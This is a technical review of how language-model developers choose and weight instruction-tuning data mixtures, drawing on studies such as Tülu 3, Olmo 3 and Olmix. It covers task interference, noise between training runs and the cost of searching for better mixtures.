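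The estimated effects were similar across model sizes and between Qwen3 and Mistral, but they changed on a dataset of cancer-research abstracts. That dataset was much smaller, so the comparison is less reliable. If the pattern holds, a developer could apply measurements from a small model to a larger one, but could not assume that critiques hurt performance on multi-hop questions in every subject. Models trained on mixtures chosen for one target task also scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the other tasks. Similarly, Meta's hand-set weights improved some abilities but weakened reasoning.

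### Conflicting gradients

The most common explanation for interference is that tasks pull the model's shared parameters in different directions. A gradient, calculated from a task's examples, shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's loss on that task. If gᵢ is the gradient for task i, training on a mixture follows the weighted sum of all the gradients. After a small step of size η, the loss on task j changes by approximately

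−η × Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ · gⱼ).

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step for task i also helps task j. When it is negative, the step for task i makes task j worse, and a larger weight wᵢ increases the harm. The formula also shows that a task with large gradients can dominate training even if its weight is small. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) warns against naive mixing in reinforcement learning because of such imbalances.

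*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) measures gradient conflict directly, using the cosine similarity between gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) on up to 200 examples from each dataset. Zhu and colleagues instead trained on each subject separately and compared the total changes in parameters. The changes overlapped substantially, and those for mathematics and code pointed in opposite directions. Yet training on all the subjects together did not lower the mathematics or code score, so opposing changes from separate training do not necessarily mean that two tasks will interfere in a mixture.

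Other evidence shows only that tasks share parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that 15 tasks mostly activated the same neurons and parameters in two small models. They also added eight groups of parameters, called experts, and let each task use four. With 15 tasks, some sharing of experts was unavoidable. Sharing makes conflict possible, but it also allows one task to help another.

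There is another reason to doubt that gradient conflict is the whole explanation. The dot product of two tasks' gradients is the same in both directions, so a single measurement cannot explain why training on definitions helps with multi-hop questions while training on multi-hop questions hurts performance on definitions. Either something must change during training, or the tests must respond differently to the same changes in the model.

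Some training methods delete the part of each task's gradient that opposes another's, but this does not seem to help much. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that large studies found ordinary training does just as well once researchers tune the task weights, and that the methods' reported gains came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. These studies concern multitask training in general, but they suggest that good weights can provide much of the benefit claimed for the more complicated methods.

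### Clashes of format

Tasks can also interfere because they teach different ways of answering. Super-NaturalInstructions has short answers, averaging 39 tokens. In Wang, Ivison and colleagues' study, training on it lowered the model's score from 39.3 to 4.5 on BBH, which they ran with prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. The model's score on MMLU, which only requires choosing between options, rose by more than seven points. The drop on BBH was probably more because the model learned to answer without writing the steps than because it lost its ability to reason. Flan 2022 has even shorter answers on average, but it includes some step-by-step solutions, and training on it did not lower the BBH score.

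Dong and colleagues also removed conversations about code and mathematics from ShareGPT, which reduced it from about 86,000 examples to 63,000. With all the remaining data, the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 47.5 to 49.1, the same as after training on mathematics alone. HumanEval rose from 14.6 to 17.7, close to the 18.4 from code alone. Almost all of the interference therefore came from chat examples on the same subjects as the specialised data. Dong and colleagues suggest that differences in how the datasets present these subjects act as noise. This would mean similar tasks can interfere more than unrelated ones.

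Format probably also explains some of Siboni and Rostami's results. Their scoring rule counts an open answer as correct if it closely resembles a reference answer, so a change in style can lower the score. When they considered only one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

### Shared skills

Tasks may help each other because they draw on the same skills, and researchers most often suggest this for mathematics and programming. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) estimates how much individual training examples influence a model's answers, and finds that difficult mathematics problems have more influence than easy ones on both mathematics and coding. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits a formula to the effects of different kinds of training data, and estimates that mathematics data improves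 performance on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, more than code does.

Direct training results are less encouraging, because data for one skill lowered scores on another in two studies. In Wang, Ivison and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought data raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0 but lowered coding from 28.6 to 23.7. A coding dataset raised coding to 34.2 but lowered GSM8K slightly, to 13.5. Zhu and colleagues also found that training on mathematics alone slightly lowered coding performance, and vice versa.

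These findings are compatible with Jung and Jung's if the two subjects share skills but training on only one also teaches the model a narrow style of answering. A mixture would keep examples of both styles, so the shared skills could show up in the scores. None of these experiments measures the skills separately from the style, so this remains a hypothesis.

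## How do model developers choose their mixtures now?

Most developers who publish their methods measure whether a source of data helps, then use judgement to decide how much of it to include. A few calculate each source's share from test results, but there is little evidence that this works better than an experienced person's choice. Nearly all of this information comes from open projects, because the companies with the strongest models publish very little about their mixtures.

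### Building the best mixture for each skill

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, chose 939,344 examples for tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Its researchers first trained Llama 3.1 on their previous mixture, Tülu 2, and looked for skills in which it lagged behind the best models. For each of these skills, they collected public datasets and generated new examples with other language models. They also dropped some older datasets that seemed worse than newer ones.

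Next, the team trained separate models for individual skills. For each skill, they kept the mixture that gave the best score on that skill, ignoring all other scores. A model trained for only one skill should score about as high on it as the available data allows, so the team used these scores as targets for the general model.

They then combined the specialist mixtures and revised the result over several versions. They added or removed datasets to improve skills that still lagged, and took fewer examples from very large datasets. They also removed examples that overlapped with the tests, which lowered the scores slightly.

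The targets show which skill is furthest below its potential, but not which weight to change or by how much. A low mathematics score might mean that the mixture has too little mathematics data, or that other data in the mixture interferes.

The final mixture is 36% mathematics, 15% code, 12% general chat, 12% safety, 11% knowledge, 11% multilingual data and 3% precise instruction following, counted by examples. Many of the amounts are round numbers. The team used 100,000 of the 241,307 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with chatbots, and 10,000 of 35,357 examples about scientific papers. They took 50,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct 2, which has almost 22 million. If they had sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, OpenMathInstruct 2 would have supplied 94% of the mixture.

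### What each part of the mixture contributed

After settling the mixture, Lambert and colleagues removed four kinds of data, one at a time, and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. The "persona" data are problems that a language model wrote from the viewpoint of many imaginary people. They include mathematics, code and precise instructions, so they overlap with the mathematics data. The last column is the average of the tests not named in the previous column.

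| Data removed | Share of mixture | Average of 12 tests | Most affected tests | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.1 | – | – |
| WildChat | 11% | 58.9 | AlpacaEval: 12.4 to 7.5 | 64.4 to 63.5 |
| Safety | 12% | 58.0 | Safety: 93.1 to 74.7 | 57.1 to 56.5 |
| Persona | 30% | 58.6 | IFEval: 72.8 to 53.6 | 58.9 to 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 36% | 58.2 | GSM8K: 76.2 to 64.1; MATH: 31.5 to 23.5 | 61.3 to 61.1 |

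Each removal mainly hurt the skill that the data covered. Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that they improve safety with little effect on other skills. The mathematics data fit that description even better, because removing them barely changed the average of the ten other tests, although they make up more than a third of the mixture.

Precise instruction following is another skill that needs little data. The only examples in the mixture devoted to it are 29,980 of the 284,919 persona examples. They make up 3% of the mixture, and their removal probably accounts for most of the 19-point drop on IFEval.

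The same experiment also suggests that the mixture contains more mathematics than necessary. Removing the persona data cut about two-thirds of the mathematics examples, but the MATH (competition problems) score fell by only 1.4 points and the GSM8K score rose by 0.6. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K fell too, but their table shows the rise. The remaining third of the mathematics examples gave nearly the full benefit, though they came from different datasets and may have been better data.

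These differences in the averages are larger than the noise. Five runs of the complete 8-billion-parameter model, which differed only in their random seeds, averaged between 59.8 and 60.1. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a wider range than the effect of any removal in the table, so a single run of the larger model could not have shown whether a source helped.

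The four removals have the same weakness as Google's leave-one-out tests, since they compare a source's chosen share only with zero. They were also done too late to guide the choice of weights.

The mixture that scores best after instruction tuning may not produce the best finished model, because later stages of training also change the scores. After instruction tuning, the team trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The AlpacaEval score of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 12.4 after instruction tuning to 34.5 at the end, a much larger gain than the five points from WildChat. Its safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5.

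Lambert and colleagues also found that their software could unintentionally change the effective weights. To save memory, training programs often split a batch into smaller groups and process them in turn. Theirs averaged the loss within each group before combining the groups, so the grouping affected how much short answers counted relative to long ones. The team switched to summing the loss over all tokens, which generally gave better results on their early mixtures. Two developers using the same published mixture could therefore be training with different effective weights.

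### Adding one source at a time to a fixed base

The same institute used a more standardised test for its next generation of models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe a base mixture of 100,000 examples, small enough to train on with little compute but good enough to give meaningful scores. To test a candidate source, they added up to 100,000 of its examples to the base, trained a model, and compared it with one trained on the base alone.

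They did this separately for a "thinking" model, which writes out long reasoning before answering, and for an "instruct" model, which answers directly. The table shows some of the results for the thinking model. Its base mixture came from OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked solutions in mathematics, science and code. For the last two rows, the team replaced the code in the base mixture instead of adding to it.

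| Training data | Average of 9 tests | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.2 | 35.7 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 19.0 |
| Base + multilingual chat | 41.9 | 39.6 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Base + English-centred chat | 44.2 | 48.8 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| Base + precise instructions | 45.9 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 34.2 |
| Base + safety | 40.9 | 40.9 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 |
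| Base + SYNTHETIC-2 (verified answers) | 47.3 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Base with Nemotron code | 34.5 | 26.6 | 74.4 | 22.6 | 16.6 |
| Base with new Python problems | 36.9 | 29.4 | 72.1 | 30.5 | 18.1 |

Ettinger and colleagues concluded that every dataset helped on at least one test, so they included some of each. That standard is easy to meet, because with nine tests even a useless dataset would probably raise one score by chance.

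The test also changes the mixture and the amount of training data together, because adding a source can double the total. Every added source raised the AlpacaEval score, including the safety data, which raised it from 19.0 to 33.0. Some of that gain may come from longer training, or from adding any ordinary conversation to data that otherwise consists of worked solutions.

The team used these experiments to choose which sources to include, but the final amounts do not follow from the scores. SYNTHETIC-2 raised the average most and supplies 5% of the final mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model. The new Python problems lowered the average when they replaced the original code, but they supply 21%, about five times as much as the OpenThoughts code. The team may have had good reasons for this, such as the number of examples available or a wish for a stronger coding model.

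The results for the instruct model show how much the amount of added data can matter. Adding safety data lowered the HumanEval score from 23.2 to 14.0 and the average of eight tests, none of which measured safety, from 29.0 to 27.0. Safety data may have made up as much as half of the examples in the mixture tested. Similar data had almost no effect on other skills in Tülu 3, where it made up 12% of the examples. Safety data makes up 5% of the final instruct mixture.

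In these tests, a data source did not always help most with its own subject. Adding precise-instruction data raised the GSM8K score from 30.1 to 42.2, while adding mathematics data raised it to only 39.7.

For the preference training that follows instruction tuning, the team compared hand-set mixtures with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts, in which they limited WildChat to 35% as a matter of taste. They then tested what happened when they removed a subject or gave it half of the mixture. Giving code more weight made the model worse at coding. The team used these results and what they call "expert intuition" to design nine mixtures by hand, which did better than the near-uniform sample.

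That is one of the few direct tests in which informed judgement beats a simple default. However, it concerns preference data, and picking the best of nine candidates gives an advantage over a single baseline because some candidates will score well by luck.

### Amounts inherited from earlier mixtures

Developers usually start from an existing mixture. Ettinger and colleagues based their instruct mixture on the one used for OLMo 2, their institute's previous model, and many of the datasets in the new mixture are almost exactly the same size as in Tülu 3.

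| Dataset | Examples in Tülu 3 | Examples in Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Persona mathematics | 149,960 | 149,958 |
| Evol CodeAlpaca (code) | 107,276 | 107,270 |
| Aya (multilingual) | 100,000 | 99,987 |
| FLAN | 89,982 | 89,981 |
| OpenMathInstruct 2 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 50,000 | 49,965 |
| TableGPT (tables) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Whole mixture | 939,344 | 2,152,112 |

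The small differences probably come from filtering. The whole mixture more than doubled, mainly because the team added reasoning problems, logic puzzles, tool use and more chat. Each dataset in the table therefore lost 56% of its weight, even though its size hardly changed. The developers seem to have decided how many examples to add and let the weights of the older datasets fall as a result.

This approach makes sense if the amount of data for a task is what matters, as Dong and colleagues found when they could add data freely. Developers can also carry a choice made for one model in 2024 into later models without testing it again. Other laboratories reuse the data too. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a Tülu 3 mixture as one of three fine-tuning set-ups for comparing pretraining methods.

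### Adjusting shares over repeated trials

Some teams test how much data to use from each source, as well as which sources to use. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open 7-billion-parameter model from China's Zhongguancun Academy, describes trial runs with different proportions of data for mathematics, code, conversation and complex instructions. Too much long worked reasoning made the model wordy and worse at following instructions. The team then repeatedly adjusted the shares of long reasoning, direct answers and strict formatting instructions.

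They call the resulting mixture "Pareto-optimal", which means that no score could improve without another falling. But a limited number of trials can show only that none of the other mixtures tried was better on every test, and several mixtures will usually meet that condition. One might be better for mathematics and another for following instructions, so someone still has to decide which matters more.

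The main description of the tuning data divides it into only two categories, 96.46% general data and 3.54% "agentic" data, in which the model searches the web, repairs software or operates a computer terminal. These are percentages of examples, and the agentic share of tokens is probably much larger.

The same team searched for its pretraining mixture more systematically, by training a 0.3-billion-parameter model on about 30 billion tokens and adjusting the candidate mixtures according to its loss and test scores. Ettinger and colleagues also developed new methods for choosing the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3, but relied more on judgement for instruction tuning. This may be because pretraining costs far more, so a poor mixture wastes more money.

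Both teams also put instruction data into the last part of pretraining, often called mid-training. The *ZGCM-1* team included examples derived from Tülu and FLAN at that stage. Instruction-tuning mixture weights therefore no longer describe all the instruction data a model sees, and the model may already have seen many examples of a skill that has a small share of the mixture.

### Calculating shares from test results

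A team at ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, used measured gains to set the shares directly. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes how they divided about a million examples into mathematics, code and everything else, then found the best way to select examples within each group. They gave each group a share of a 150,000-example budget in proportion to how much its data improved the average test score. If gᵢ is the improvement from group i, the rule is

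wᵢ = gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃).

This gave 44,000 examples of mathematics, 17,000 of code and 89,000 of other text. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on only one of these groups. The baseline is Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, which Alibaba tuned from the same pretrained model. AIME is a mathematics competition, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Training data | Average of 11 tests | IFEval | AIME 2024 | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench |
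|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's baseline | 55.01 | 82.62 | 29.17 | 25.60 | 23.65 |
| Mathematics only | 56.64 | 76.52 | 42.50 | 26.30 | 20.36 |
| Code only | 54.87 | 79.11 | 33.33 | 22.80 | 23.35 |
| Other text only | 59.31 | 75.79 | 31.67 | 63.90 | 22.75 |
| Calculated mixture | 60.99 | 77.08 | 44.17 | 61.50 | 23.65 |

The mixture beat the baseline by 5.98 points, but the comparison is between two companies' entire tuning recipes rather than two sets of mixture weights. More than half of the gain comes from ZebraLogic, and the team warns that some of the training text other than mathematics and code may resemble its puzzles. Training on that other text alone reached 59.31, so adding mathematics and code raised the score by only 1.68 points.

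The mixture beat two alternatives, one based on the number of distinct topics in each group and one that removed examples with similar meanings. Neither used weights chosen by an experienced developer.

The published shares don't follow exactly from the averages in the table either. Mathematics improved the average by 1.63 points and other text by 4.30, while code lowered it by 0.14. With these figures, the formula would give about 41,000 examples to mathematics, 109,000 to other text and none to code. The team must have used different scores or adjusted the result.

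A more basic problem with the rule is that it rewards each group for what it does alone. When the team raised the share of code, the score on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, rose from 88.60 to 91.00, but the coding score did not improve. The mixture also scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than the mathematics-only model did, with fewer than half as many mathematics examples. So a specialist model's score, which Lambert and colleagues used as an approximate upper bound, is not a strict limit.

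Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) at China Telecom went further towards prediction. In *Ruyi2 Technical Report*, they write that they have moved away from "blind empirical guesswork". They experimented on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and fitted splines, smooth curves made of joined segments, to show how each category of data affected performance. They then used the curves to choose the ratios for a family of models with up to 14 billion parameters.

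In principle, such curves estimate how the score changes as a source's share rises, which leave-one-out tests and single additions don't. But Song and colleagues' account of the tuning data includes neither the curves nor a comparison with hand-set ratios, so we can't tell how accurate the predictions were. The team itself also made some of the larger decisions, such as dividing tuning into a first stage with varied general instructions and a second with much more mathematics and code, and repeating some of the general data in the second stage at a fixed ratio.

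### Better examples or better weights?

Developers often change which examples they use and how much weight each task gets at the same time, so it is hard to know which change helped. Filtering for quality does this automatically. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction rᵢ of the examples from task i. If the developer trains on everything that remains, the task's new weight is

wᵢrᵢ / (w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ).

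Filtering out examples can change the task weights without anyone deciding to change them. If two tasks start with equal weights and a filter keeps 80% of one task's examples and 40% of the other's, their weights become 67% and 33%.

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) found that filtering for quality changed the task mix when they combined Tülu 3 with SmolTalk, a mixture of about 1.1 million examples from Hugging Face. They had a language model label every example by task and rate the quality of the request and the response. They first took about 100,000 examples from each mixture and kept only the best-rated, about 80,000 in total. This cut the share of information-seeking requests to 12%, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk.

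They then relaxed the quality limits for tasks that had lost too much, which added about 3,000 examples. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the GSM8K score rose from 66.64 to 69.45 and HumanEval from 48.76 to 51.22. The average across 14 tests rose by only 0.22 points, to 48.55, still below the 48.88 for the unfiltered SmolTalk sample.

The full-sized version, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples and did slightly better than either original. It averaged 51.62, compared with 51.38 for SmolTalk and 50.32 for Tülu 3. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 35.89, 35.49 and 35.16, respectively. The paper's table has identical scores for two tests, GPQA and MuSR, which looks like a copying error. But the averages are probably right, because they are consistent with the 8-billion-parameter models scoring about 28 or 29 on GPQA, close to their scores in the smaller experiment.

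TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is only 0.24 points, about the same as the difference between random seeds in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 runs. The more convincing result is that careful selection matched SmolTalk with 27% fewer examples. The experiment does not show how much the weights contributed, because TuluTalk differs from the datasets it was built from in both its examples and its task proportions. To separate these effects, a developer could filter the data and then sample the tasks in their original proportions.

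The *NebulaExp-8B* team ran a cleaner test of data quality. They took a set of 100,000 examples and removed 7,106 whose answers failed a correctness check, which could change the weights only slightly. Scores rose from 28.75 to 32.50 on AIME 2024, from 22.08 to 29.17 on AIME 2025, and from 81.15 to 83.36 on IFEval. The team concluded that correct data matter most and that the sampling method comes second. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so the AIME gains are uncertain even though the team averaged scores over 16 attempts.

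The results in *ZGCM-1* don't fully support its conclusion that quality matters more than volume. Discarding about half of the candidate examples raised the average score on six tests from 67.78 to 68.83. The BBH score rose by 10.10 points, more than the total gain across all six tests, so the other five scores must have fallen by about 0.8 points on average. The filter may also have changed the balance between tasks in a way that favored BBH.

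Tülu's history gives a rough idea of how much the data and the weights each matter. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3 with the Tülu 2 mixture and 60.1 with Tülu 3. That gain of almost 12 points came from replacing and enlarging the data, along with new weights. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, changing only the weights of Tülu 3 from size-proportional to equal lowered the score by about five points. The two comparisons use different tests. Equal mixing is also a poor choice for that collection, so a sensible adjustment of the weights would probably change the score by less than five points. For a developer with mediocre data, finding better examples is probably a better use of time than adjusting the weights.

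### What developers disclose

Meta published the instruction-tuning mixture for Llama 3 in its 2024 technical report. General English made up 52.66% of the examples, reasoning and tool use 21.19%, code 14.89%, exam-style questions 8.14%, multilingual data 3.01% and long documents 0.11%. Meta said it adjusted the mixture in each round of training to do well across many benchmarks, repeating some high-quality sources and using only part of others. It based the long-document share on experiments, which showed that about 0.1% gave the best balance between long and short tasks. Meta did not report which alternatives it tried for the larger shares.

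Few model developers release their training data. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found no released post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Luo and colleagues distinguish three levels of openness. Outsiders can use closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini but cannot inspect how they were trained. The developers of open-weight models, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama, release the finished model but generally not the exact pretraining data. Only open-recipe projects such as Olmo publish enough for others to reconstruct the training. Nvidia is a partial exception among large companies because it releases some of its post-training datasets, which both the Olmo 3 and NebulaExp-8B teams used.

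Anyone can work out the weights in Tülu 3 or SmolTalk by counting the examples in the published data, but Djuhera and colleagues complain that developers often don't report which experiments led to the ratios. Without the rejected mixtures and their scores, other researchers can copy a mixture but can't tell whether a share of 10% was clearly better than 5% or simply a convenient number. The leading companies may have much better methods for choosing weights, but they haven't published enough for outsiders to know.

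## Why are trial runs and intuition not enough?

A systematic method fixes only some of the weaknesses of setting weights by hand. It lets developers search more widely, account for interactions between sources and update the weights when the data change. Random variation between training runs still affects the results, and developers still have to decide which abilities a model should have.

### The number of possible mixtures

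With k sources, and weights that are all multiples of 1/s, the number of possible mixtures is

(s + k − 1)! / (s! × (k − 1)!).

If the weights of seven data sources are set in steps of 10%, there are 8,008 possible mixtures. Steps of 5% allow 230,230, and steps of 1% allow about 1.7 billion. Meta tried ten mixtures for OPT-IML.

Each trial took a lot of compute. Iyer and colleagues tuned their 30-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for 19 hours, or 1,216 GPU-hours. Ten such runs take 12,160 GPU-hours. The full 10% grid would take about 9.7 million GPU-hours and the 5% grid about 280 million. Neither grid would include the weights that Meta chose, 4/2/20/25/45/2/2.

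Trials take far fewer GPU-hours with smaller models and newer hardware. Lambert and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model in 192 GPU-hours, though the 70-billion version took 3,200. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the 17 datasets in Tülu 3, using at most 200,000 examples per run. Their 460 runs took 13,119 GPU-hours, barely more than Meta's ten runs. But 17 datasets can be combined into 5.3 million mixtures when weights are set in steps of 10%, so 460 runs cover only a tiny part of the grid.

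Counting mixtures makes the problem look harder than it is, however. Similar mixtures usually give similar results, so a developer can fit a formula to a modest number of trials and use it to predict the rest. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, measured how many trials this takes in pretraining. They trained 30-million-parameter models on mixtures of m kinds of text and fitted a separate formula for the loss on each test:

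predicted loss = c + exp(a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ).

The formula has m + 1 unknown numbers, so fitting it requires at least m + 1 runs. With m between 6 and 24, about 3(m + 1) runs were enough to find a mixture close to the best known one.

By that rule, seven sources need 24 runs. If each run used as much compute as one of Meta's ten trials, the 24 would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, 2.4 times the total for the ten trials. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for instruction tuning, but it suggests that Meta ran too few trials by a factor of two or three rather than hundreds.

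Weighting individual tasks is much harder. The same rule would require 5,523 runs for 1,840 tasks, and no developer could form a considered opinion about that many weights. An automatic method has the most to offer here, because the alternative is a default rather than someone's judgement.

### Changing one source at a time

Developers often test one change at a time, which can miss the best mixture when sources affect one another. Suppose a mixture starts with 80% chat, 10% mathematics and 10% code, and any added mathematics or code replaces chat. The table gives invented average scores.

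| | Code 10% | Code 20% | Code 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 10% | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| Mathematics 20% | 49 | 52 | 51 |
| Mathematics 30% | 48 | 51 | 50 |

From the starting mixture, which scores 50, the developer can raise either mathematics or code alone to 20% or 30%. All four changes lower the score, so the developer keeps the original weights. The best mixture has 20% of each and scores 52, although adding the separate effects of the two increases would give 48. This could happen if mathematics and code teach a shared skill that the model learns only when it is trained on enough of both.

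Real tasks do interact. For example, Siboni and Rostami found that one harmful kind of task could cancel most of the benefit from the others. Their results don't show how often interactions create a false peak like the one in the table. Testing every pair of tasks for interactions is impractical in a large collection, since 1,840 tasks form almost 1.7 million pairs.

Some systematic methods have the same blind spot. The simplest formula for predicting a score is linear:

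predicted score = b₀ + b₁w₁ + … + bₖwₖ.

A linear formula has no term for interactions, and its highest value always comes from giving the entire mixture to the source with the largest b. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues use a linear formula as one of their baselines, and avoid this result by choosing only among mixtures they have already tested. Their own method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes little more than that similar mixtures get similar scores. It could represent the peak in the table if there were trials close enough to that peak.

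### Noise between identical runs

Training twice on the same data with the same mixture weights produces two different models, because a random seed determines the order of the examples and sometimes the starting values of some parameters. Three teams have measured this effect in instruction tuning. Lambert and colleagues repeated their Tülu 3 runs with different seeds. Luo and colleagues tuned two versions of their 2-billion-parameter model on each of two mathematics-heavy mixtures, using three data orders each time. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and repeated one set-up with three seeds.

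| Model | Identical runs | Measure | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 5 | Average of 12 tests | 0.3 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 3 | Average of 12 tests | 2.6 |
| Puro-2B, four set-ups | 3 each | GSM8K | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Qwen, 35 billion | 3 | Average of Greek reasoning tests | 7.7 |

Developers often choose mixtures based on smaller gaps than these. Meta's three best mixtures were separated by 0.4 points in their plain averages, and Google's final weights beat equal weights by 0.8 points on MMLU. Neither team measured its noise in these comparisons, so we can't say whether the gaps are real.

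In the Greek experiment, three identical runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which shows how misleading a single run can be. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so the drop is partly due to formatting errors. Before running this check, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent several weeks blaming the data for their disappointing scores and had built five more training sets to fix it. The differences they had been interpreting were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between identical runs.

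They also calculate how many runs a reliable comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and Δ is the true difference between two mixtures, each mixture needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs to give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their σ was 4.4 points, so a difference of 6.3 points would need 11 runs of each mixture and one of 3.2 points would need 40.

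For Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was about 0.13 points, so by the formula one run of each mixture is enough to detect a one-point difference. For the 70-billion-parameter model it was about 1.3 points, and the same comparison would take about 37 runs of each mixture, or almost 240,000 GPU-hours. These figures are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. In the Greek experiment, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model in that experiment also activates only a few of its many expert subnetworks for each token, which may make its training noisier than usual.

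Noise in the scores is a bigger problem when picking the best of several mixtures. If ten mixtures are equally good, their highest and lowest scores will still differ by about three standard deviations of the noise on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.55 points would be enough to produce the 1.7-point spread among Meta's ten mixtures.

The tests themselves also introduce error. With Meta's 250 test examples per task, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Even formatting affects scores. In an early version of Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that five ways of marking where each message begins and ends gave average scores between 51.6 and 53.0.

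Algorithms rely on the same noisy scores. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues' method reached an average of 59.19 on the 7-billion-parameter model when it used trials on the smallest model, and 59.35 when it used trials on the 7-billion model. The 0.16-point gap is about half the range of scores among the five identical 8-billion Tülu 3 runs. Still, fitting a formula averages out some of the noise, which is an advantage over comparing mixtures in pairs, because it uses every trial to estimate the effect of each source.

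### Which tests count

The best weights depend on what the developer wants the model to do well. Longpre and colleagues' leave-one-out experiment at Google illustrates this, with three published scores for each of eight mixtures.

| Measure | Best of the eight mixtures | Its score | Score of the final hand-set weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Final hand-set weights | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Held-in tasks | Equal weights, no program synthesis | 66.9 | 66.4 |
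| Chain-of-thought tasks | Equal weights, no P3 | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| Average of the three | Equal weights, no program synthesis | 52.0 | 51.5 |

The hand-set weights give the best result on MMLU, which the team used to rank its sources, but not on the other two scores or the average. An algorithm that maximises the average would drop the program-synthesis data, because none of the three scores measures coding ability. That would correctly solve the problem as stated but leave the developer with a worse coding assistant.

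The best mixture can also depend on how many worked examples the prompt contains. In Meta's trials, the score on held-out PromptSource tasks was highest with 25% PromptSource in the training mixture when the prompt had no worked examples, and with 45% when it had five.

Chen, Ouyang and colleagues found similar conflicts among 76 mixtures for the 7-billion-parameter model. The mixture with the best overall average ranked last on HumanEval, and the worst mixture overall clearly beat it on several tests. They also tried choosing a mixture by the 12 tests that the Tülu 3 team had used during development. That mixture did less well once they included tests the team had held back.

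When mixtures are ranked by their plain average score, tests whose scores vary more between mixtures have more influence on the ranking. In the same experiments, scores on IFEval and HumanEval varied widely, while those on GSM8K and MATH changed little. The ranking therefore favours mixtures that are good at following precise instructions, even if the developer cares just as much about mathematics. Rescaling the scores or setting a minimum score for each test would reduce this effect, but someone has to choose the scale or the minimum, and an algorithm can at most require the developer to state that choice.

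### Recipes go out of date

Good weights may stop working well when developers add, remove, rewrite or regroup data. Chen, Murray and colleagues studied this problem in pretraining, drawing on their institute's work on successive Olmo models. They started with web text divided into 24 topics and changed the collection five times, ending with 64 groups that included code in 15 programming languages and scientific papers by subject. Recalculating every weight after each change took 832 small training runs in total. On 52 tests, the final mixture improved the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by 12.2% compared with sampling each group in proportion to its size.

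They then tried a method that needs fewer runs. It keeps the unchanged groups in their old proportions and treats them as a single block, so only the block's total weight and the weights of the new or altered groups need recalculating. Suppose three sources have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the calculation gives a new source 60%. The old sources then share the remaining 40% in the same proportions, so their new weights are 10%, 10% and 20%. This method took 216 runs, 74% fewer than the previous method, and improved the loss by 11.6%.

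The shortcut works less well when old and new sources affect the same abilities. For instance, adding a large amount of code may change the best weight for web pages about software development. When Chen, Murray and colleagues also recalculated some of the older weights, including that one, the improvement rose to 12.0% with 272 runs.

For instruction tuning, the Olmo 3 team manually kept the datasets it reused from Tülu 3 in their old proportions to one another. The *Olmix* method also calculates how much weight the reused datasets should have in total.

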